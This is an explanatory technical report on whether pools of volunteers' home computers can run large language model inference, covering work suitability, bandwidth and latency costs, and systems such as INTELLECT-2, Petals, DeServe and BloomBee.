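*INTELLECT-2 Release* (Prime Intellect, 2025) describes inference as "embarrassingly parallel and communication-free", which would make it as easy to divide among machines as the DES key search. That is true of processing 100,000 separate leases if every machine holds the whole model, but not of generating one long answer with a model spread across fifty homes.

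An organiser can ask five questions about a job before giving it to a pool:

- Can its parts run without talking to each other? A piece that one node can finish alone is a work unit. Each lease is one.
- Are the messages small? Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, put home connections at 20 to 500 megabits per second. At 20 megabits, a 100-kilobyte lease takes a twenty-fifth of a second to send, but 62 gigabytes of model weights take nearly seven hours.
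- Does the job tolerate delay? Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeServe*, separate online serving, where a user is waiting, from offline serving, where only total output matters. They note that OpenAI charged half price to customers who would wait up to 24 hours.
- Can someone check the results cheaply? A computer can run tests on a program in seconds, but checking a lease summary means reading the lease.
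- Does the model fit on one node? Two H100s can hold a model with 70 billion weights, according to Wu and colleagues, but it takes eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. If the model has to be split, the nodes must exchange data for every token.

The table applies these questions to eight jobs. The last column gives a judgement of whether a model small enough for one node is likely to be good enough, which changes as small models improve.

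| Job | Independent parts? | Small messages? | Tolerates delay? | Cheap to check? | Small model good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reading of documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| Scanning a codebase for flaws | Mostly, but some flaws span many files | Yes | Usually | Yes for a reported flaw, no for a missed one | For simpler flaws |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for mathematics, code and fixed formats | Depends on the quality needed |
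| Many attempts at one problem | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only with tests, a proof checker or similar | If it succeeds now and then |
| Evolutionary search | Within each round | Yes | Yes | Yes, since it needs a scoring program | Often |
| Live chat | Between chats, not within one | Yes | No | No | For everyday questions |
| One long chain of reasoning | No | Yes on one node | Depends on the user | Sometimes, at the end | Often not |
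| Agents that share changing state | Only in part | Not for long | Poorly | In part | Often not |

Live chat is more practical on separate machines than the table suggests. By Wu and colleagues' figures, a message takes about 60 milliseconds to cross the United States. That delay hardly matters if one node writes the whole reply, but it adds up quickly if data has to cross the country for every token.

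Code scanning results are unusually easy to check when they include an attack, because the attack either works or fails. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A pool could confirm such exploits by running them, but it has no equally easy way to confirm that a node that found nothing searched properly.

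Agents that share changing state are worst suited to separate machines. If ten agents edit the same program, each edit can leave the other nine with outdated copies. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. An organiser can reduce the conflicts by giving each agent its own part of the program, but someone still has to make the parts work together.

### The part that has to run in order

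Most large jobs include some work that nobody can divide, such as planning at the start or merging results at the end. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. If a fraction s of the job must run in sequence and N equal machines share the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine, and 5 of those hours are work that must be done in sequence. Ten machines would finish it in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under 6, and a thousand in about 5.1. No pool can finish in less than 5 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20 times. If only 1% of the work is sequential, the limit is 100 times.

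The limit applies to data centres as well. On this job, an owner with 100,000 machines would finish less than six minutes ahead of a pool with 1,000 machines of the same speed. The owner would gain much more from running the 5 sequential hours on faster hardware. A pool therefore needs at least one very fast node for the sequential part, or it will fall behind on that part however many machines it has.

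Evolutionary search has a sequential step in every round. A model proposes many variations on a program or design, a scoring program ranks them, and the best become the starting points for the next round. If every node waits for the slowest one to finish the round, a few old computers can delay the whole pool. Organisers can avoid most of the waiting by letting nodes build on whichever results have arrived, although some nodes will then start from designs that others have already improved.

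The formula also gives an optimistic estimate because it leaves out the time needed to send work, replace nodes that disappear and collect the results.

### Many attempts at one problem

A pool can also set many nodes to work on the same problem and keep the best answer, a method called repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

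1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. A model that solves it one time in a thousand needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Each attempt is a separate work unit, so repeated attempts suit a pool very well.

A right answer among many attempts is only useful if someone can recognise it. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. A thousand attempts will yield about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check. Voting doesn't necessarily help either. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

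Attempts also tend to fail on the same questions, because every node runs the same weights. Suppose a model averages 15% on a set of questions. If it had a 15% chance of solving each question on any attempt, 20 attempts would solve about 96% of them. If it always solved 15% of the questions and never solved the rest, 20 attempts would still solve 15%.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts at each, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. If each attempt had independently had a 15.9% chance on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so a large share of the bugs were close to impossible for this model. Where answers couldn't be checked automatically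 and were chosen by vote or with a second model, results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

### Trying more often or thinking for longer

A holder can use the same compute for one longer chain of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI lists a score of 47% for Qwen2.5 32B and 62% for a version that DeepSeek retrained to reason at length. Some of the gain may come from the retraining itself rather than the extra tokens.

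Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses of compute more directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2. The model did best on easy problems when it revised one answer repeatedly, but did better on harder ones with a mixture of separate attempts and revisions. Adjusting the mixture to the difficulty let them match plain parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

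That result suggests a pool's total compute overstates what it can do, because some of it goes into separate attempts that would have been more useful as revisions of a single answer. An owner with fast chips can also do many revisions in the time a home computer needs for a few. A sensible pool would run many chains of revisions at once and make each as long as the deadline allows.

A single task can require a long chain of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens and takes 38 minutes for an average task in the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of AI ability. Inkling 2 Mini gets the same overall score but averages 9 minutes per task, despite writing about 152,000 tokens. A thousand extra computers would let a pool run a thousand more such tasks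 at once, but each task would still take 38 or 9 minutes, depending on the model.

### INTELLECT-2: attempts from many nodes, training in one place

Prime Intellect put the idea into practice in 2025, with two weeks of runs that used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely.

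The attempts came from strangers' nodes, so trusted validators checked a sample of them with a method called TOPLOC before the training cluster used them. The problems came from a set of 285,000 (259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming), all with answers that software could mark right or wrong. In each round the nodes produced 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. When all 16 attempts at a problem succeeded or all failed, comparing them provided no training signal, so the trainers discarded the group and asked the nodes for more. This extra work helps explain why the attempts took so much more compute than the training.

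The attempts are short texts, but the model changes after each round, so the nodes need the new weights. Relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to send out these 62 gigabytes. In the first of two main runs, the nodes needed about 22 more minutes to supply enough checked attempts, and training took another 22. If these steps had run one after another, each round would have taken 58 minutes.

The team avoided most of the waiting by letting nodes use weights from two or more rounds earlier, so that sending, attempting and training could happen at the same time. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, learning was as good with a delay of up to four rounds as with none. The overlap kept the training cluster busy almost continuously, but more volunteers could not have made a round much shorter than the 22 minutes of central training.

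The requirements ruled out many ordinary homes. Downloading the weights over a 100-megabit connection would take 83 minutes, or nearly four rounds, and the trainers usually rejected attempts made with outdated weights. Jaghouar and colleagues say consumer GPUs could do the work, but the nodes ran the model at 16 bits per weight, which would have required at least three 24-gigabyte gaming cards.

Epoch AI's count of more than 800 nodes is also a poor guide to how many people took part. The acknowledgements name 18 contributors, at least two of whom seem to be team members. The list may be incomplete, but some contributors probably ran many nodes each.

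The finished model was only slightly better than the one they started with:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the starting model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and suggest that a better base model or better problems would have produced larger gains. The result therefore isn't evidence that the nodes worked badly, but it does mean that the run was more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a way to produce a useful model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI.

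### SYNTHETIC-2: four million worked answers

Generating synthetic data is simpler because the model doesn't change, so nodes need to download it only once. Prime Intellect first collected two million reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from DeepSeek-R1 (*SYNTHETIC-1 Release*, 2025). It started a second run in June 2025 and published four million more traces in July.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined the project within three days. DeepSeek-R1-0528, then the strongest open reasoning model, generated answers to the harder tasks for use in training other models. Three smaller models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights, attempted every task that software could mark, and their success rates showed how difficult each task was. The software-marked tasks included mathematics, programming, puzzles and exact formatting. Other tasks, such as questions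 from public forums, had no definite answer, so another model judged the replies.

This pool did useful work with a large model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The model was too big for most nodes, so the software could divide its layers among several of them. In Prime Intellect's published example settings, however, it ran either on one server with eight H200s, a data-centre chip with more memory than the H100, or across two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. The pool also included many RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards, but 736 of its GPUs, or 59%, were in eight-GPU servers of H100s or H200s.

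Contributors to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) either connected their own GPUs or rented some from the company and donated them to the run. Even if every GPU had been as fast as an H100, the pool would have had less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### A small model on every machine, or a large one across many

A pool can avoid splitting a model across nodes by choosing one small enough to fit on each. That doesn't count as matching an owner who runs the larger model, but it may get more useful work out of the same machines.

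Kimi K3 needs at least 49 RTX 5090s, while a compressed 27-billion-weight model fits on one. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, nearly four times as many as the smaller model. With a long queue of work, the same cards could therefore make roughly four small-model attempts for each K3 attempt of equal length. If K3 solved a problem 60% of the time, the small model would need a success rate of about 20% per attempt to match it in four attempts, assuming independent attempts and a perfect checker.

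Splitting a model across machines also slows it down. Wu and colleagues lost 58% of throughput when they ran an existing system across the United States. If K3 lost as much, the small model would get about nine attempts for each of K3's and need a success rate of only 10%. These figures favour small models for programming with good tests, but the extra attempts don't help with the leases, because nobody can easily tell which of nine summaries is right.

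Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, were 6 to 12 months behind the overall frontier. The best open-weight models of any size were then about three months behind, so the consumer models trailed them by roughly three to nine months. Epoch AI warned that the real gap might be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

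The best open models have kept improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, 93 days behind the best public closed models on that date. If small models are still 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, they are 3 to 9 months behind K3.1 Pro. Osman's (2026) talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, implies a longer wait. Osman expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of 2026's largest open models, only in late 2027, about 18 months after the talk, and calls that estimate conservative.

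Test scores show that the gap depends heavily on the job. The table compares two laptop-size models from Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) with a stronger one from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Inkling 2 Small's developer had promised to release its weights but had not yet done so.

| Test | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Qwen3.8 27B | Inkling 2 Small |
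|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 20 | 20 | 31 |
| AutomationBench-AA (automation) | 53% | 48% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working by typed commands) | 30% | 6% | 13% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 7% | 15% | 29% |

A pool that automates routine work might lose nothing by using the smaller models, while one that answers expert questions would lose a lot. Ordinary home machines are further behind. The best open model that uses fewer than 4 billion weights per token scores 11 overall, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). Even that model's 15 billion total weights would nearly fill an 8-gigabyte RTX 4060 at 4 bits each.

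Compression also reduces quality to some extent. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss at 1 to 3 points on an earlier version of the index when developers reduce a model to about 4 bits per weight. Averages can hide failures that matter in unattended work. Ellis, who runs a small software business, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that local Qwen models were useful enough to pay for a graphics card within two or three months. Ellis still would not trust them unsupervised, because they sometimes invented facts or got stuck in endless loops, especially when compressed to fit a consumer GPU.

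## How can one large model run across many people's machines?

If a model is too large for any one member's computer, the pool has to split it across several. Those computers then exchange data for every token, so the internet connections between them can limit the pool as much as their chips do.

### How many graphics cards the leading models need

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists the sizes of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 and their scores on the Progress Index, which estimates general ability. The table's file sizes are estimates that assume every model takes as much space per weight as Kimi K3. The last two columns divide each file size by the memory of an RTX 5090 (32 gigabytes) and an RTX 4090 (24 gigabytes).

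| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Progress Index | Estimated size | RTX 5090s | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 | 1,560 GB | 49 | 65 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 | 431 GB | 14 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 | 308 GB | 10 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 | 420 GB | 14 | 18 |
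| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 | 100 GB | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 | 1,337 GB | 42 | 56 |

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*) and would need 18 RTX 5090s. Mistral published the weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

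A pool does not always need the largest model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fits on four RTX 5090s and scores slightly higher than the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8.

The card counts are minimums because they leave no room for the KV cache. Wu and colleagues put the cache for Llama 3 70B, an older open model, at 1.25 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, the tenant's 25,000-token lease would need about 7.6 gigabytes.

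Storing whole layers also wastes memory on small cards. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and a node in a pool normally holds complete ones. K3 has 93 layers, according to Hugging Face's *kimi k3*, so they average about 17 gigabytes each. An RTX 5090 can hold one of these layers but not two, which raises the requirement from 49 cards to about 93.

Further compression helps only if it is drastic. K3's weights already take up about 4 bits each, so converting them to another 4-bit format saves no memory, as a Hugging Face user pointed out. A community version on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, would shrink the average layer to about 9.4 gigabytes. Three layers would fit on an RTX 5090 and 31 cards could hold the model, though quality would probably suffer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre accelerators for the original, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s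 open weights are here*.

### Why pools split models between layers

Data centres often use tensor parallelism, which divides every layer among several GPUs. All the GPUs must combine their results before the next layer can start. This works well inside one server. Using vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, Wu and colleagues got 253 output tokens per second with tensor parallelism in a single data centre. Between two American regions about 58 milliseconds apart, the program stopped with an error, which they thought might come from the delay or a lack of bandwidth.

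Even without errors, the waiting would make this method impractical for a home pool. K3 would need at least 93 exchanges per token. If each took 30 milliseconds, the GPUs would spend 2.8 seconds per token waiting.

Pipeline parallelism gives each node a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Nodes communicate only between stages, when one sends the next its activations, the intermediate numbers that represent a token partway through the model. For LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, Chen and colleagues measured 416 kilobytes of activations for a batch of 32 requests, or 13 kilobytes per request. In the same data centre, vLLM ran at 89 tokens per second with pipeline parallelism, slower than with tensor parallelism, but the pipeline still worked across the country.

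### How long each token takes

Chen and colleagues add up three costs at every stage:

time per step = sum over all stages of (compute time + link delay + batch size × activation size ÷ bandwidth)

One step produces one new token for each request in the batch. Suppose eight nodes each hold an eighth of a model and take 5 milliseconds to compute their part. Every link between nodes, including the one that returns the result to the first node, has a delay of 30 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 60 megabits per second. The activation sent over each link is 7,168 two-byte numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, and takes 1.9 milliseconds to send. For one request, a step takes 8 × (5 + 30 + 1.9) = 295 milliseconds, so the user gets about 3.4 tokens per second.

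Link delay accounts for 240 of those 295 milliseconds, so ten times the bandwidth would raise the speed only from 3.4 to about 3.6 tokens per second. At 3.4 tokens per second, the 110,000-token task that takes Qwen3.8 27B 38 minutes in Artificial Analysis' tests would take nine hours.

Now suppose the pool handles 64 requests in a batch. Computing takes only slightly longer, because each node reads its weights once for the whole batch. Wu and colleagues measured 66.6 milliseconds for one request and 80.2 for 64. But each link must carry 64 activations, which takes 122 milliseconds. If we keep the compute time at 5 milliseconds for simplicity, a step takes 1.26 seconds and the pool produces about 51 tokens per second in total, or 0.8 per user.

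Bandwidth matters much more for the batch than it did for one user. Ten times the bandwidth would raise the batch's total throughput to about 170 tokens per second.

Reading a long prompt is also slow over home connections. The lease is only about 100 kilobytes of text, but its activations take up 358 megabytes, and each stage has to send them to the next. This would take 48 seconds on each of the seven links between stages, or more than five and a half minutes in total if each stage waited for the whole prompt. If the nodes sent the activations for about 1,000 tokens at a time, later stages could start early and the transfers would take about a minute in total.

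By the same formula, a few large nodes generate tokens much faster than many small ones. With the same links, a chain of 93 RTX 5090s would take about three seconds per token for K3, even if each card computed its layer in a millisecond. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold 31 layers apiece, leaving about 120 gigabytes per server for the cache. If each server took 5 milliseconds to compute its layers, they would generate about nine tokens per second. A pool of universities or small companies that own such servers could therefore run the largest models much faster than a pool of gamers.

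### Petals and the problem of disappearing nodes

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) presented Petals, a peer-to-peer system that ran models with more than 50 billion weights on unreliable machines. The largest was BLOOM, with 176 billion. A user's program, the client, kept the small parts that convert tokens into numbers and back, while other people's machines, the servers, held the layers.

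Each server measured its own speed and published it, along with the layers it held, in a directory stored across the participants' machines. The client measured the delay to candidate servers and chose the chain of servers with the shortest estimated time. A new server took the consecutive layers that would most increase the pool's total throughput. If all the servers holding certain layers left the pool, others switched to those layers.

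A client can't send each new token to whichever server is free, because the KV cache for the earlier tokens is stored on particular machines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "execution affinity" in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*. If a server disappears, so does its part of the cache.

Petals therefore kept two caches. Each server held the usual KV cache for its own layers, while the client stored every activation it had sent to each stage. When a server failed, the client found a replacement and sent it the stored activations together. The replacement used them to rebuild the missing cache, so the other stages didn't have to repeat any work.

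Borzunov and colleagues tested the effect of failures by splitting a smaller version of BLOOM into four stages and making 1% of transfers fail. A 128-token answer takes 512 transfers, so only about one attempt in 170 would finish without a failure. Software that restarted the answer after every failure averaged 0.18 tokens per second, while Petals averaged 3.4. The restarting software did not finish a 1,024-token answer within an hour. When nothing failed, Petals was slower, at 11.4 tokens per second against 17.1 for the restarting software, which Petals' developers attributed to their software being less mature.

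They also ran the full BLOOM on 14 real servers in Europe and North America. The machines belonged to individuals and university laboratories and had connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. Most of the GPUs were gaming or workstation cards, such as the RTX 2080 Ti and A5000. A single user got 0.83 tokens per second, compared with 2.46 on one server with three A100s, which were among the best data-centre GPUs of the time.

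The difference was partly due to the distance between the servers and partly to the volunteers' slower GPUs. In a separate test with three A100s on simulated network links, cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second reduced the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds then reduced it to 1.23. Those results fit the formula, in which delay matters more than bandwidth for a single user.

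The 14 servers did relatively better at processing large batches of existing text, which resembles prefill. They handled 179 tokens per second, or 64% of the single server's 280.

The realistic alternative for someone without access to a large server was to keep BLOOM in main memory and copy its layers to the GPU for every token. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that this would generate at most 0.18 tokens per second. Together, the volunteers were therefore at least four times as fast as any one of them could be alone, but still far too slow for today's long chains of reasoning.

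### Keeping the GPUs busy

In the example with a batch of 64, each GPU computes for 5 milliseconds in every 1,260 and is idle the rest of the time. A pool can recover much of this idle time by dividing the batch into micro-batches, smaller groups that travel through the pipeline separately. A node can then compute one group while its results for the previous group are still on their way to the next node.

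With eight groups of eight requests, each group takes 8 × (5 + 30 + 15.3) = 402 milliseconds to complete a round. All eight groups move through the pool at once, so it produces about 159 tokens per second instead of 51, and each user gets 2.5 tokens per second. Very small groups are less efficient because every node must reread its weights for each group.

Real gains can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues divided 32 requests into two groups of 16 and sent them through three nodes. Throughput rose by 40% on 20-megabit links, by 5% at 250 megabits and not at all at 500. Groups of eight did worse than groups of 16 in every test.

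More groups also need more space for their caches. If a node has 8 gigabytes of GPU memory for the KV cache, eight groups get one gigabyte each and 16 groups get half a gigabyte. Wu and colleagues' system, DeServe, moves the caches of waiting groups to the computer's ordinary memory and brings them back just before they are needed. It reserves two areas of GPU memory for this, so that one cache can be in use while the other area is being refilled:

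memory per group = (cache memory − 2 × swap area) ÷ number of groups + swap area

With swap areas of 2 gigabytes, each group gets 2.5 gigabytes when there are eight groups and 2.25 when there are 16. DeServe can therefore add enough groups to cover a long network delay without making each of them tiny. The connection between the GPU and main memory limits the size of the swap areas, because each transfer has to finish while the GPU computes another group.

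Wu and colleagues compared DeServe with vLLM on Google Cloud machines, first in one data centre and then between the eastern and western United States:

| System | One data centre (output tokens per second) | Across the US |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, tensor parallelism | 253 | Failed |
| vLLM, pipeline parallelism | 89 | 37 |
| DeServe without the new methods | 195 | 138 |
| DeServe with cache swapping and extra groups | 445 | 434 |

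vLLM's pipeline lost 58% of its throughput across the country, while the full version of DeServe lost about 2%. At simulated delays of 16 to 64 milliseconds, Wu and colleagues report that DeServe was 6.7 to 12.6 times as fast as vLLM's pipeline. That comparison exaggerates how much the methods help with distance, because DeServe was already five times as fast as vLLM's pipeline inside one data centre.

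The small loss is the more important result for pools. If users can wait and there are enough requests to fill the pipeline, distance alone need not reduce total output by much. But the test used cloud data centres and prompts that averaged 256 tokens. DeServe processed around 870 tokens per second, about half of them input and half output. At 14 kilobytes per token, each link would need a steady 100 megabits per second, more than many homes can upload.

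Wu and colleagues also calculated how fast a pool must be to pay for itself. The break-even throughput is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the price of a token. They used a market price of $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 70B and hardware prices from around October 2024:

| Source of eight GPUs | GPU | Cost per hour | Break-even tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | L4 | $13.88 | 4,283 |
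| RunPod, a GPU marketplace | RTX 4090 | $5.52 | 1,704 |
| io.net, a GPU marketplace | RTX 4090 | $3.69 | 1,139 |
| Owners who accept mining income | RTX 4090 | $0.35 | 108 |

The last row assumes that owners would accept what they could earn by mining cryptocurrency. At that price, DeServe's 870 tokens per second would be more than enough to break even, but it would fall short at all the others. The comparison is rough because the speed test did not use RTX 4090s. The mining price also seems too low for a pool that runs all day. Eight RTX 4090s at full power draw about 3.6 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would use up the whole 35 cents. If the market price of tokens halves, every break-even figure in the table doubles.

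### Choosing machines and shortening the chain

A pool with many different GPUs needs a way to choose which of them should work together. The system in *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this in two phases. It first assigns layers to GPUs, aiming for as many complete copies of the model as possible with few stages in each, and keeps each copy within one region. It then picks a route for every request, using speeds that the GPUs publish every second or two. A route can combine stages from different copies if some machines are busy.

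To compare possible layouts, Parallax calculates a score:

score = (number of copies)^α ÷ (compute time + average stages per copy × link delay)

The setting α determines how much weight extra copies get in the score. Suppose a pool has four cards that can each hold half a model and six that can each hold a sixth. The large cards make two copies with two stages each, and the small ones could add a third with six stages. If α is 1, compute time is 50 milliseconds and the link delay is 10 milliseconds, adding the third copy raises the score by about a quarter. It lowers the score slightly if the delay is 100 milliseconds, so Parallax would then leave the small cards out.

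In its best result with Qwen3-32B, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, against 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. Its average advantage was 1.58 times. The tests used seven rented gaming cards in several data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, although Tong and colleagues describe these machines as "real volunteer nodes". The result shows that careful scheduling helps with mixed hardware, but not how Parallax would cope with home connections or with volunteers who switch off their computers.

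The planning itself should not limit a larger pool, since assigning layers took less than 9 milliseconds for 256 GPUs and choosing a route took less than 7 milliseconds per request.

BloomBee, a system that Chen and colleagues built on top of Petals, focuses on reducing communication. They first measured the problem by running LLaMA-30B with Petals on three RTX 5090s. Communication took 17.8% of inference time when the cards were in a data centre, and 56.6% when cards of the same kind were spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The nodes sent the same amount of data in both cases, but each transfer took 10 milliseconds in the data centre and 58 across the three states.

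One remedy is to use fewer machines. BloomBee can move the KV cache to main memory, which makes room for more layers on each GPU, so LLaMA-30B fits on two GPUs instead of three. On 20-megabit links, two GPUs produced 21.6% more tokens per second than three, because removing a slow link saved more time than losing the third GPU added. BloomBee's planner also leaves out any node whose connection would slow down the others.

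BloomBee can also make the messages smaller without changing the model's output. Each number in an activation takes two bytes, and the first bytes contain more repetition than the second. BloomBee separates the first bytes from the second before compressing the data, which reduced each transfer from 416 kilobytes to 313. Compression and micro-batches together raised throughput by 76% on 20-megabit links. They didn't help on 500-megabit links, so the system turned them off.

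BloomBee's largest gain over Petals, 1.76 times, came at 20 megabits per second. It produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about two per request. In a more realistic test with an A100 in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee reached 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for another system, Helix.

The slowest test also suggests that the time formula underestimates delays. Sending 416 kilobytes at 20 megabits per second should take about 170 milliseconds, but Chen and colleagues measured 269 milliseconds.

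### When guessing ahead slows a pool down

Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through a large model. A small draft model quickly proposes several possible continuations, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts three tokens, the user gets all three from that pass. This could help a pool, where each pass is slow, but the nodes have to send activations for every candidate, including those the large model will reject.

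In the eight-node example, suppose the draft model proposes 16 candidate tokens and the large model accepts an average of three per pass. For one user, a pass takes 525 milliseconds instead of 295 but delivers three tokens, so speed rises from 3.4 to 5.7 tokens per second. For a batch of 64, each link carries 1,024 activations and a pass takes 16 seconds, so total throughput falls from 51 tokens per second to 12. These figures exclude the draft model's running time and any extra computing needed to check the candidates.

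Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth above which speculation pays off:

break-even bandwidth = B(N − a)D ÷ [(a − 1) × link delay + (a − m) × compute time − c/n]

Here B is the batch size, N the number of candidates, a the average number of tokens accepted, D the size of one activation, c the draft model's running time, and n the number of nodes. The checking pass takes m times as much computing as an ordinary step. Speculation becomes more attractive as link delay grows, because each trip it avoids saves more time, and less attractive as batches get larger.

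BloomBee lowers the threshold by discarding weak candidates early. After the first node runs its layers, a small predictor estimates which candidates the full model is likely to accept, and the node sends only those onward. This removed 60% of the candidates and kept 96% of the acceptance rate. In the batch of 64, the same pruning would raise throughput from 12 tokens per second to about 28, still well below the 51 the pool gets without speculation.

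Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. Pruned speculation raised throughput by 12.5% in a data centre and made almost no difference at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it reduced throughput from 95 tokens per second to 75. BloomBee therefore measures the bandwidth and turns speculation off when the connection is too slow.

### Splitting mixture-of-experts models

All the models in the first table are mixture-of-experts models, so a pool has to store far more weights than it uses for each token. K3 therefore needs a long chain of nodes, each of which does very little work before waiting for the network.

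Data centres can place different experts on different chips, a method called expert parallelism. Each token's activation travels to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and the results travel back. K3 has experts in 92 of its 93 layers. At 30 milliseconds each way, these trips would add up to 5.5 seconds per token, so expert parallelism is even less suitable for the internet than tensor parallelism.

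A pipeline avoids those trips by keeping all the experts of a layer on one node. Chen and colleagues tested this on four nodes with Mixtral-8×7B, an older mixture-of-experts model. Communication again took most of the time, and micro-batches improved throughput by 11.4% on 20-megabit links. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and K3 has 896, so we can learn little from the test about how well a chain of home computers would run today's largest models.

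mesh-llm's *Pool GPUs to run larger models* describes another approach. Every node gets the parts of the model that all tokens use, plus some of the experts. The most important experts go on every node and the rest are divided among them. Nodes then answer requests without exchanging any data, so this is as fast as running a smaller model locally. But a node that never contacts the others can't use an expert it doesn't have. Its answers may therefore differ from the complete model's, and a pool that worked this way would not be doing the job with the same model.

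### What people can run today

Mesh LLM, the free software behind that page, is one of the easier ways to start a pool. It connects nodes with networking software from iroh. McKelvey (2026), writing for iroh in *Mesh LLM*, explains how the system worked in July. A user can start a private pool with colleagues or join a public one, where other people's machines handle data from the user's prompts. The system has no central server, although two relays help machines that can't connect directly.

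Mesh LLM runs a model on the user's own machine if it fits, or sends the request to another node that has already loaded it. It splits a model across nodes only when no single machine can hold it. For example, one node might run layers 0 to 15 while another runs layers 16 to 31.

The project's own figures suggest that software greatly affects speed. An early version needed 558 network round trips per token, and its developers reduced that to 8. At 30 milliseconds per round trip, this would cut the wait from almost 17 seconds per token to about a quarter of a second. They also report that speculative decoding, with the draft model running locally, raised throughput on programming tasks by 38%.

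McKelvey's list of more than 40 models ends with mixture-of-experts models of 235 billion weights, about a twelfth of K3's size. Splitting such a model by layers lets several modest machines run it when none could hold it alone, but McKelvey gives no speeds for this over home connections.

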